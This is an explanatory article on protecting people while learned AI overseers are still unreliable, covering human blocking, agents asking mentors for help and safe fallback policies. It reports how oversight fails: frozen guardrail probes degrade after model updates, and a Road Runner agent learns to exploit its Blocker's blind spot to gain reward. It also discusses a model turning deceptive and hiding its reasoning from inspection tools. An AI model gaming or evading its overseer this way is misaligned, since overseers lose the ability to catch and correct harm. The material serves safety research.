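# How AI systems are guarded before their learned overseers become reliable

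## Why a learned overseer is weakest when it is first needed

A learned overseer is a trained component that judges what another AI system does and can block an action, reject an output or give it a low score. Developers use one when people can neither write the rules by hand nor watch every decision. The overseer learns to judge from examples, and the system it guards may start acting before enough examples exist. Something else has to protect people during this early period, which lasts from when they first need the overseer until it passes a test they can rely on.

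### Policies and the components that judge them

The guarded system follows a policy, which the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions, so it determines what the robot does next in a given situation. In most current systems the policy is a neural network. It is commonly trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. "Model-free" reinforcement learning methods find good policies purely by trial and error, without building a model of how the world works. A warehouse robot trained this way would have to knock over a stack of boxes to learn which turning speed is too fast.

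A safety critic is a learned estimate of how likely an action is to lead to failure later. It is usually a function Q_safe(s, a), which *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes as evaluating the safety of action a in state s. For the warehouse robot, the input might be a camera image and a proposed sharp left turn, and the output might be a 30% chance that a stack falls.

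A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score outputs. For example, people might compare pairs of draft replies to a customer's complaint. The reward model learns which kind they prefer, and the developer then trains a chatbot to score well on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the score is only a proxy for human preference. A chatbot pushed too hard towards a high score can produce replies that score well but that people dislike. The reward model's errors therefore carry over into the chatbot.

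A safety classifier labels a request, output or action as allowed or blocked. A bank might use one to block messages that ask its customer assistant how to get round a fraud check. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), companies increasingly run such a classifier as a separate small model, partly because safety training inside the main model is expensive to update.

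### The circularity

The warehouse robot's safety critic has to distinguish turns that topple a stack from turns that do not, so it needs examples of both. Records from other machines are of limited use because this robot has its own weight, speed and driving patterns. The most informative failures are its own, and it produces those only by driving. During that early driving, the critic cannot yet identify which turns to stop, so it is least reliable when the robot is also untrained and makes most of its mistakes.

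*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), in which people blocked dangerous moves in Atari games, points out that without prior knowledge, a model-free learner avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar. Caution during training does not solve this problem. In a navigation experiment in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), several standard methods had to visit an unsafe state before they could ask a person to label it. They mostly avoided such states, so training looked safe, but their reward models never learned to recognise the danger and the finished agents often ended up in unsafe states.

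*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of actions and observes only whether each choice does damage. The simplest rule in the paper drops an action for good the first time it does damage. This rule never discards a perfectly safe action, and it finds every unsafe one in a finite expected time as long as each remaining action keeps some chance of being chosen. But the learner must suffer one failure for each unsafe action it finds. An action that does damage with probability p takes 1/p tries on average to fail, so finding ten unsafe actions that each fail one time in fifty would take ten failures and about 500 risky tries. No better rule can avoid this, short of refusing to act, because the learner cannot distinguish an unsafe action that has not yet failed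 from a safe one. If the designer tolerates a small failure rate, the learner needs still more evidence, since a single failure no longer proves that an action exceeds the limit.

Ten failures may be acceptable when a failure is a dropped box, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider irreparable failures in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at every step, μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, to get the chance of surviving the whole run. A system that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. The total chance of catastrophe has to shrink, which is far harder to achieve than the goal in most learning theory of shrinking the average mistake over time. They call the problem "hopeless" if the agent can learn only by trying actions, since any untried action might be excellent or disastrous.

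Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm with access to a mentor either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never errs. Avoiding both outcomes requires that the mentor's behaviour be simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense and that advice about one situation carry over to similar ones. The agent can then act alone in familiar states and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops this scheme further.

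Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in any computable environment will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or so limited that it can no longer reach its own destruction. This happens because such an agent has to keep trying everything. The proof assumes that the environment never offers near-perfect reward forever. Few practical systems have this guarantee, so the theorem is more useful as a reason not to aim for it than as a prediction of what a given robot will do.

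All of these results depend on the learner's ignorance, and a little outside knowledge changes them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

### Oversight from the start of a language model's training

A version of the same circle arises in training language models. A developer starts with a network with random parameters, pretrains it to predict a vast body of text, and then post-trains it to behave as an assistant. *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing alignment research, considers when an overseer could join this process. An overseer here is something with access to the model's internals that checks for misalignment (aims other than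 those the developers intended) even when the model's behaviour in training looks fine. The forum's *AI Oversight* page, last edited in September 2022, takes its definition of oversight from the post.

Ideally, the overseer would penalise any move towards unacceptable behaviour from the first training step, so that the model never became misaligned. But a newly initialised network is "a random soup of tensors". It has no features or algorithms for an inspection tool to find, and it produces random text in response to prompts designed to expose bad behaviour. People cannot check so large a network unaided, and many proposals build the overseer from a strengthened copy of the model being inspected, but an untrained network cannot help with inspection. Some pretraining therefore has to come before any oversight. The author thinks this is dangerous because the model could become deceptive in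 the meantime and hide its reasoning from the tools, or the overseer could itself be misaligned.

There is good evidence that developers learn little from inspecting a network early in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, on language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. A second language model explained each feature, and the researchers scored the explanations. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, although their features were simpler and tended to track single words or word fragments. Developers can therefore get a good score near the start of training even if the network has learned nothing.

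*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining itself can introduce misalignment. Models of 6.9 billion parameters were pretrained on different mixtures of text, then given scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out text about AI lowered this to 31%, while adding invented documents about badly behaved AI systems raised it to 51% and adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. After identical post-training, the model with good examples was still clearly the most aligned, though the one with bad examples now did better than the ordinary model. These results show that pretraining data affects alignment, but they come from multiple-choice answers, which measure a model's inclination and not whether it could conceal it. Adding the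 good examples only in the last tenth of base training also gave most of the benefit, which suggests that missing the very start may matter less than the post suggests.

Other habits form partly before post-training and partly during it. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from 30 open model lineages. They marked checkpoints that failed a simple comprehension screen as "hollow", a practical example of models too undeveloped to examine. In most lineages, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no evidence was present before post-training. But the particular questions on which a released model gives way were determined mostly during post-training, and the pretrained base predicted little of that pattern. A developer who examined the base carefully would therefore still have to examine the finished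 model.

The post's argument assumes that no trustworthy overseer exists outside the training run, and that a model could learn to deceive before anyone could usefully inspect it. One reader disputes the first assumption, arguing that a previous or smaller model can bootstrap the new overseer or cross-check it, because capabilities grow smoothly and fairly predictably. That seems right for a developer who already has a trusted model only slightly weaker than the new one. But it doesn't explain how the first model in the chain came to deserve trust, which the same reader concedes is hard to establish. Another reader suggests that a barely trained network could be judged safe because it has not had nearly enough training to hide a sophisticated attack. If so, the dangerous period begins some way into pretraining, and the developer needs an overseer ready by then.

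### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

An overseer usually gives each action a score and blocks those that score above a threshold. A dangerous action that it lets through is a false negative, or miss, and a harmless action that it blocks is a false positive. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. Because dangerous actions are rare, perhaps 100 in 1,000,000, this can add many false positives for each miss it prevents.

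| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous actions missed | 20% | 2% |
| Share of harmless actions blocked | 1% | 10% |
| Dangerous actions let through | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| Dangerous actions among all those blocked | 80 of 10,079 | 98 of 100,088 |

The lower threshold stops 18 more dangerous actions but also blocks 89,991 more harmless ones, or about 5,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch. It is worthwhile if one miss does more harm than 5,000 needless interruptions. That is easy to believe for a machine that works next to people. It probably isn't true for an assistant that summarises documents, and staff who find one real danger in every thousand alerts may stop reading them.

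Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a more accurate overseer, which takes more examples to train. Early on, the developer does not know the percentages in the table, because measuring the miss rate requires many dangerous cases. An overseer that misses 20% of them would still catch all of the first five about a third of the time. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until the guarded system can learn its task.

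### Three ways an early period begins

The most obvious cause is a new task. The warehouse robot and its critic start together, with no record of failures in that building, so the critic has to learn from the same failures it is meant to prevent.

Even after the overseer has learned the task, it can become less reliable through distribution shift, a change between the cases it was trained on and those it now has to judge. The guarded system can cause this simply by improving. A reward model learns from the outputs of an early policy. As training moves the policy away from those outputs, the scores can become miscalibrated or easier to exploit, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes. More data of the old kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited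 training data for the reward model may fail to lead to the best policy if the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly. Shift does not always make an overseer fail, though. In the game Pong, the blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained on one agent stopped every catastrophe by several others, including one trained to seek catastrophes out.

The second cause is a model update that leaves the old overseer in place, which can weaken oversight overnight. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and then updated the language model. When the base version of Mistral-7B was replaced with its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.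 In another update, between two releases of the instruction-tuned model, detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The standard summary of accuracy, which measures how reliably harmful prompts score above harmless ones, barely changed in both cases, so a developer who watched only that figure would have missed the problem. In 7 of the 18 comparisons, however, the false-positive rate stayed within a factor of two of its starting value. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that under simulated drift in a model's internal representations, a classifier's confidence hid that it had stopped working.

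This kind of early period can be short. In the nine comparisons that began from a base model, Shire and Kim restored the false-positive rate by using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold, with no new labels. Resetting the threshold this way controls only the false-positive rate. Checking how many harmful prompts still get through requires labelled harmful prompts.

A new kind of misuse changes what people ask for, even when the task and the model stay the same. In spring 2026, a safety classifier that the security company Sangfor had in production began receiving requests for help with gambling, a category absent from its training. Ming and colleagues found that it caught 42.58% of the harmful ones. With requests framed as role-play, it made the opposite error and blocked 66.87% of the harmless traffic in the test. A largely automated retraining process closed such gaps in 16 to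 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Over two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats, and human staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data.

Those hours don't include the time before anyone notices a threat. Sangfor's process starts only when its staff have confirmed a threat and gathered at least 30 examples from customers' reports, internal testing or published research. Many operators have far fewer examples. *LiSA* (2026), a method for adapting safety classifiers after release, observes that real failures are sparse and are found through occasional user reports, and that repeated retraining is often impractical.

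Until the learned overseer becomes reliable, people can block the system's actions or give advice, and the system can fall back on policies already known to be safe. Developers can also train on earlier or simulated data, deliberately overestimate danger, time human labels to keep pace with a changing policy, and limit what a new model may do and who may use it.

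## People who block or advise until a learned overseer can take over

The most direct protection during the early period is a person, who can either watch everything the system does and block dangerous actions, or give advice when the system requests it. Constant watching catches mistakes that the system does not detect, but it takes up all of the person's attention. Giving advice on request takes far less time, but it works only if the system can detect when it needs help.

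### Blocking by hand, then by classifier

Much of the later work on blocking builds on the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, in which a person sits between a reinforcement learning agent and its environment. At each step, the person sees the current state and the action the agent proposes. The person lets the action through unless it is catastrophic. In that case, the person sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. An action counts as catastrophic if the person finds it unacceptable even from a beginner. For example, a car that is learning may drive too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. The person's decisions define this standard, so nobody has to write it as a formula.

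The researchers recorded each state, the action the agent proposed and whether the person blocked it. They then trained a classifier called the Blocker on these records to make the same decisions. Under the scheme, the person keeps watching until the Blocker does well on decisions left out of its training, and then the Blocker takes over permanently.

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote. An agent can avoid all of these by changing its action at the last moment, so the overseer doesn't need to be good at the game. Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agent themselves. They slowed each game down, checked every frame for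 about 4.5 hours, and then trained the Blocker, which guarded the agent alone at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the scheme, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders had none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000, but an agent that plays for 16 million frames at the lower rate still dies about 1,600 times.

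### Why penalties alone never reached zero

Blocking may have to continue indefinitely, because even a large penalty may not teach an agent to avoid catastrophes entirely. Saunders and colleagues tested this with agents that received the penalty but that nobody blocked once the initial human oversight had ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents had to cause some catastrophes to learn from them, but the rate could in principle have dropped quickly to zero. Instead, it settled at a low level above zero.

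In Pong the main cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it goes on training on other things. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen stops collecting examples of what happens there. Further training then wears away its aversion until it tries the bottom again and has to relearn the lesson. The researchers checked this by switching off the agent's learning, its randomness, or both, and counting how often it attempted a catastrophe with the Blocker in place:

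| Agent after mastering Pong | Attempted catastrophes per game |
|---|---|
| Still learning, some random choices | 0.012 |
| Still learning, no random choices | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off, some random choices | 0.003 |
| Learning switched off, no random choices | 0 |

Stopping the learning cut the catastrophe rate by three quarters, but removing the randomness alone did not help. In the agent that was still learning, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten, long after the agent had mastered the game. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs a guard that does not forget, which is why the Blocker stays in place. The evidence for forgetting comes only from Pong. The comparison is weaker in Space Invaders, where the learning algorithm limited every reward to +1 or −1 and so could not apply a penalty large enough to outweigh the agent's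 other rewards.

### An agent that profits from the Blocker's mistakes

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying. If it lost a life at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where points were easier to earn than on the second. The agent was therefore rewarded for any way of dying that the Blocker failed to recognise, and ordinary trial and error steered it towards the Blocker's weaknesses.

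The first serious attempt failed this way. Deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. This position looks unlike the others in the game, and the Blocker did not prevent the deaths. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to a final 0.0001.

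Checking the labels took 20 minutes, compared with 4.5 hours of watching, and helped a great deal, so it is probably the first thing to do when a Blocker performs poorly. The failure also shows that a good early record is weak evidence that a Blocker will keep working. This one worked for millions of frames because the agent had not yet found the gap. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes, which would supply examples of the new behaviour, but someone would still have to notice the change in time.

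### How much human time it takes

The time a person spends watching, C, is the average time per decision, t, multiplied by the number of observations the person has to label. Most of those observations are harmless, and the Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, N. If one observation in every ρ is an attempted catastrophe, the person has to look at ρ × N observations to collect them. This gives the formula of Saunders and colleagues:

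C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, a decision took 0.8 seconds on average, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 attempted catastrophes. The total is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

That figure depends on the agent being bad at avoiding the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, perhaps one trained on a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples to teach the classifier to recognise the bottom of the screen would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 330 eight-hour working days.

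A safer agent supplies examples of harm more slowly, which lengthens the period before the overseer can take over. If the agent is 600 times more careful, the overseer takes 600 times as long to train. The extra care may not reduce the harm done before the handover. If the person misses one attempted catastrophe in a hundred, about one will have happened by the time the Blocker has its 120 examples, whether collecting them took an afternoon or a third of a year.

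Whether such a careful agent still needs a Blocker depends on how long it will run. An agent that makes one attempt per 100,000 frames will make 1,000 over 100 million frames, which is far too many if each one would injure somebody.

Catastrophes can also be rare because the agent takes a long time to reach the places where they happen. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to visit all the rooms with ledges to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years. Faster decisions help only a little, since people need at least 0.1 seconds for each, so any large saving of time has to come from changing ρ or N, or from not watching all the time. The task must also be slow enough for a person to step in.

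### Getting more examples per hour

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, targeted ρ directly. While the person was labelling, they hid the environment's penalties for hitting an obstacle, so that the agent would not quickly learn to keep away, and they sometimes started it right beside the obstacle. The judgement was also very easy, and each label took about 0.1 seconds. Oversight took about three hours for a sliding puck and a robot arm, and about five hours for a simulated four-legged walker. These techniques are sensible in simulation, where collisions do no harm. With a real warehouse robot, they would mean withholding the penalties that teach it to avoid the shelves, which is tolerable only if the person almost never misses a dangerous move.

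Xu and colleagues also dealt with a limit that Saunders and colleagues had accepted. Blocking the last action works only if that action can still prevent the accident. In one task, the puck moves at up to 0.025 units per step but can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs about 13 steps to stop from top speed. Their system learns a model of the environment, uses it to simulate the next several steps under the current policy, and applies the Blocker to each one. If any simulated step looks dangerous, a planner takes over early and steers away.

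A version of the original scheme with the same Blocker protected a puck that could stop at once but failed with the one that was slow to stop. The version with look-ahead had almost no catastrophes with either puck. Look-ahead also makes the person's job easier, because they only have to recognise the obstacle, not judge how early to brake. But the developer has to know roughly how far ahead the system should look.

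In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tried to shorten the period of human oversight to 25 attempts at the task, or at most 1,000 steps. Their agent first learned a model of its environment and planned with it, then continued by ordinary trial and error with the Blocker in place. In two small grid worlds it had 7 and 22 catastrophes, compared with 54 and 157 for an ordinary learner that also had a Blocker. Part of the difference came from the agent itself, since without any Blocker the planning agent had 49 and 100 catastrophes, compared with 162 and 188 for the ordinary one.

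Training the Blocker on the planning agent's behaviour mainly reduced false positives, and overall accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher than for a Blocker trained on the ordinary agent's behaviour. Prakash and colleagues report that it also caught more dangerous actions on average, but across the four amounts of data they tried, it caught 98% of them, against 98.5% for the other Blocker. In the second grid world, the Blocker trained on 1,000 steps caught every dangerous action in the held-out test, yet the agent it guarded still ended up in the water 22 times. This is most likely because the test examples came from the agent's early behaviour and did not cover what it did later. A developer who used that test to decide when to hand over to the Blocker would have been too confident.

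### Letting the agent ask

Saunders and colleagues also suggest that the person could take breaks while the agent is far from danger or in territory the Blocker has already learned, and return when the agent approaches something new. This is safe only if whatever decides when to call the person never misses a new kind of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues work out conditions under which an agent can make that decision itself, as does the follow-up paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

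In their setting, an agent acts for T steps. At each step it sees the current state and either chooses an action or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, never observes how dangerous an action was, and learns only from the mentor's answers. In the 2024 paper, its only aim is to avoid catastrophe. In the follow-up, it must also earn reward, its actions determine which states it meets next, and some moves cannot be undone.

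The assumption that advice carries over between similar states is called local generalization. Write μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and π(s) for the mentor's choice in s. Then for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and L is a fixed number. In words, using the mentor's advice for a nearby state costs little, and the possible cost grows in proportion to the distance. The follow-up paper gives the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on two otherwise similar X-rays, which probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at exactly 3 mm, a good description of the images would have to place the two spots far apart.

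The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to predict what the mentor would do, based on the mentor's past answers, including some to random queries. Before taking the predicted action, the agent checks the earlier states where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar and where the mentor chose that action. If the nearest one is further than a threshold ε from the current state, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action without asking.

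The agent will sometimes predict the mentor wrongly, but only close to a state where the mentor approved the same action, so each error adds at most L × ε to the risk. The total added risk is at most L × ε times the number of errors. With a smaller ε, each error can add less risk, but the agent needs more queries to cover the same space. In n dimensions, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/εⁿ.

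### What sublinear growth means

Regret here is the gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's. A quantity grows sublinearly if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that its average per step shrinks towards zero. For example, an agent that makes √T queries in T steps asks 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million. The share of steps on which it asks falls from 1% to 0.1%, though it never stops asking. Sublinear regret likewise means that the agent's average shortfall in reward approaches zero over time.

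For catastrophes, the total risk has to shrink, not only the average. The theorems show that the added risk over the whole run goes to zero as T, the length of the run, grows. This happens because a designer who plans a longer run can choose a smaller ε at the start, not because risk already taken disappears during the run.

The main theorem of the follow-up paper is that one algorithm can keep both regret and queries sublinear, even with infinitely many states, irreversible errors and no chance to start again. Earlier guarantees for irreversible errors required a finite number of states. The result matters because it shows that an agent can stop depending on its mentor without eventually taking a fatal risk. The result requires the mentor's policy to be simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues show that, otherwise, the possible situations can be divided into many small sections, each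 with its own correct action, so that advice about one section gives no information about the next.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem says little about how long the early period lasts. Both regret and queries may grow as fast as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), which is barely sublinear when n is large. If one ignores the constants in the formula, the numbers look like this:

| Dimensions of the state space | Share of the first million steps spent asking | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
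|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A robot with a camera receives thousands of numbers at each step. The theorem gives worst-case limits, and a real task may vary in only a few ways that matter, so an agent could do much better, though the theorem does not guarantee it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* suggests that earlier data could greatly reduce the number of queries, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

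A deeper gap is that the theorem requires the agent to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. In practice the detector would also be learned, so it would miss some unfamiliar situations and need training data of its own. The theorem therefore doesn't remove the circularity described earlier, which returns in a smaller form because the agent is least able to recognise an unfamiliar state when it has seen very few.

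The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so an agent that matches a careless mentor is careless too. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists it may be better to avoid the application. The agent must also know in advance which family of policies includes the mentor's, and it must see the full state. The model accounts for the number of queries but not for delays in answering them, and a surgeon supervising several machines could not guarantee immediate answers. The follow-up paper describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use, partly because one step takes too much computation.

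### Earlier work on delegating to an adviser

The idea of an agent that asks for help goes back at least to Clouse (1997). In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gave what she believed was the first regret guarantee for such an agent in environments with traps, which are states that permanently destroy value. Her agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best plan for it. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might have taken the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise it delegates the step to the adviser and learns from what the adviser does.

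Kosoy's adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action, but need not be skilled. If every action in the environment is safe, an adviser who acts at random is good enough. The agent can therefore perform much better than its adviser, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will match its mentor. The number of delegations grows only with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer needs about ten times as many. However, these results require the true world to be on the agent's finite list and to have a finite number of states, which is hard to arrange outside a toy problem.

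Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the finite list. Their agent judges its plans by a worst case and defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better. The probability of deferring falls to zero, and the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. But the agent must weigh too many possible worlds for any real computer to run it in general. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves related results for an agent with several mentors. Its regret relative to the best mentor is sublinear, and its own optimising does not cause any given simply describable event before a mentor has caused it. Versions that a computer could run are future work there too.

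Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who watches an agent has to recognise danger in someone else's plan, which may be too long or strange for them to see where it leads. The same person acting as a mentor only has to behave as usual, and might never stumble into that danger because they would never think of such a plan. This seems a strong reason to prefer advice as systems become more capable, provided that the agent asks before it starts on the strange plan. Blocking remains easier to justify where one glance at the current action is enough to spot the danger, as it was in the Atari games.

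### Deciding when to ask in practice

Robotics researchers have built many systems that learn from a person's corrections, and they also have to choose whether the person or the robot starts an intervention. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes methods in which an expert takes over whenever the robot struggles, and others in which the robot requests help. One of the latter, ThriftyDAgger, requests help when several copies of its policy choose different actions, which suggests a novel state, or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. The survey notes that this method is only as reliable as its estimates of novelty and of the chance of success.

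An agent's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to danger. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a simulated drive in which the car ahead suddenly turns right. An expert would intervene, but the uncertainty measure gave no warning. Later in training, the same measure triggered a request for help on a curve the agent could already handle.

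An alternative method learns to predict when an expert would step in. The expert watches the first two runs and corrects mistakes. The system uses these corrections to train a score that is low for the expert's own actions and high for agent actions that differ clearly from them. The score also spreads back to earlier steps, so the agent can ask for help before a mistake as well as during one. The agent asks when its score is in roughly the top 5% of recent values, and takes back control once its proposed action is close enough to the expert's. As the agent improves, the scores fall and it asks less often.

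With expert attention limited to 2,000 steps, the resulting driver completed 82% of its test drives, close to the expert's 84%. ThriftyDAgger reached 58%, and two methods in which the expert watched constantly reached 61% and 62%. The method saved a lot of expert time, but this isn't evidence that it makes training safer. The agents under constant watch drove 2,000 steps in total, while the one that asked for help drove about 7,700, most of them with nobody watching. Those extra steps are harmless in a simulator, but on a road they would create the danger that a human guard is there to prevent. Cai and colleagues also did not test the method with people. Their expert was a trained neural network that was always ready to respond.

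*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether language-model agents know when to ask for help. Each of its programming and database tasks has three to five obstacles, such as missing information, and the agent can resolve each one only by asking a specific question about it. The score rewards finding the obstacles but penalises needless questions, so an agent cannot score well by asking about everything. Reinforcement learning on this score improved the agents' questions and the share of tasks they completed. This is good evidence that training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask, although a missing detail in a database task is easier to notice than an unfamiliar danger. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder and more realistic problem, in which the agent never interacts with the expert during training and has to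 decide when to hand over control in a changed environment.

All of these methods need somebody to answer the agent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with no mentor, which can only act or abstain. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs but may behave unpredictably on others. If it always begins by exploring, its expected losses can be infinite in the worst case. If it explores only near what it already knows, it can gradually extend the range of inputs on which it acts. But when every input is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to begin.

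## Fallback policies already known to be safe

An agent with no mentor may have no safe way to begin unless it starts with a safe policy, usually called the baseline. The agent follows the baseline by default, learns from the results, and tries something new only when the risk looks small enough. The baseline need not be good at the task. For example, a warehouse robot that moves slowly and stops at every obstacle takes longer to do its work but rarely topples a stack.

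### Constrained Markov decision processes

Most of the theory uses a constrained Markov decision process, a model in which each action earns a reward and also incurs a cost. The agent works in episodes of H steps. In state s it takes action a, receives a reward r(s, a), incurs a cost c(s, a), and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. It does not know the rewards, costs or probabilities in advance. The designer sets a limit τ on cost, and the learner looks for a policy π that solves

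maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ

where V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the expected total reward and the expected total cost of one episode. A policy is strictly safe if its expected cost is below τ, and the gap between the two is its margin, or slack.

If the agent uses policy π_k in episode k, its violation over K episodes is

Σ max(0, V_c(π_k) − τ)

Without the "max", a cautious episode could cancel out a dangerous one. With a limit of 10, an episode with an expected cost of 14 followed by one with 6 would add up to zero violation. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that some algorithms swing between cautious and dangerous episodes in practice. A stricter version of the model, which *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses, sets a limit at each step, so low cost at one step cannot offset excess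 cost at another.

A robot with zero violation can still cause accidents, because the limit applies to expected cost. If a toppled stack has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, a robot that topples one stack per hundred episodes is within the limit. The model therefore suits harms that people can tolerate at a low rate, such as motor wear or dropped boxes. For injuries, the designer has to set a permitted rate.

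### Learning from a known safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a learner that knows a strictly safe policy and its expected cost c⁰ from one that knows only that such a policy exists and what its expected cost is.

In the first case, the learner can keep every episode within the limit, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses. It counts its visits, N, to each combination of state, action and step, and averages the costs it has seen there. It then adds an allowance for error proportional to 1/√N, so four times as many visits halve the allowance. This allowance also covers uncertainty about where each action leads. The resulting pessimistic cost estimate is almost certainly too high.

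At first, these estimates are so high that even the baseline appears to break the limit. The learner runs only the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below (τ + c⁰)/2, halfway between its true cost and the limit. From then on, the learner picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ. The eligible policies are close to the baseline at first, and more qualify as the estimates improve. The optimistic reward estimates lead the learner to try unfamiliar actions, while the pessimistic cost estimates keep those trials within the limit.

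Regret here is the reward the learner gives up compared with the best policy that respects the limit. With |S| states and |A| actions, Liu and colleagues prove that over K episodes it is at most of the order of

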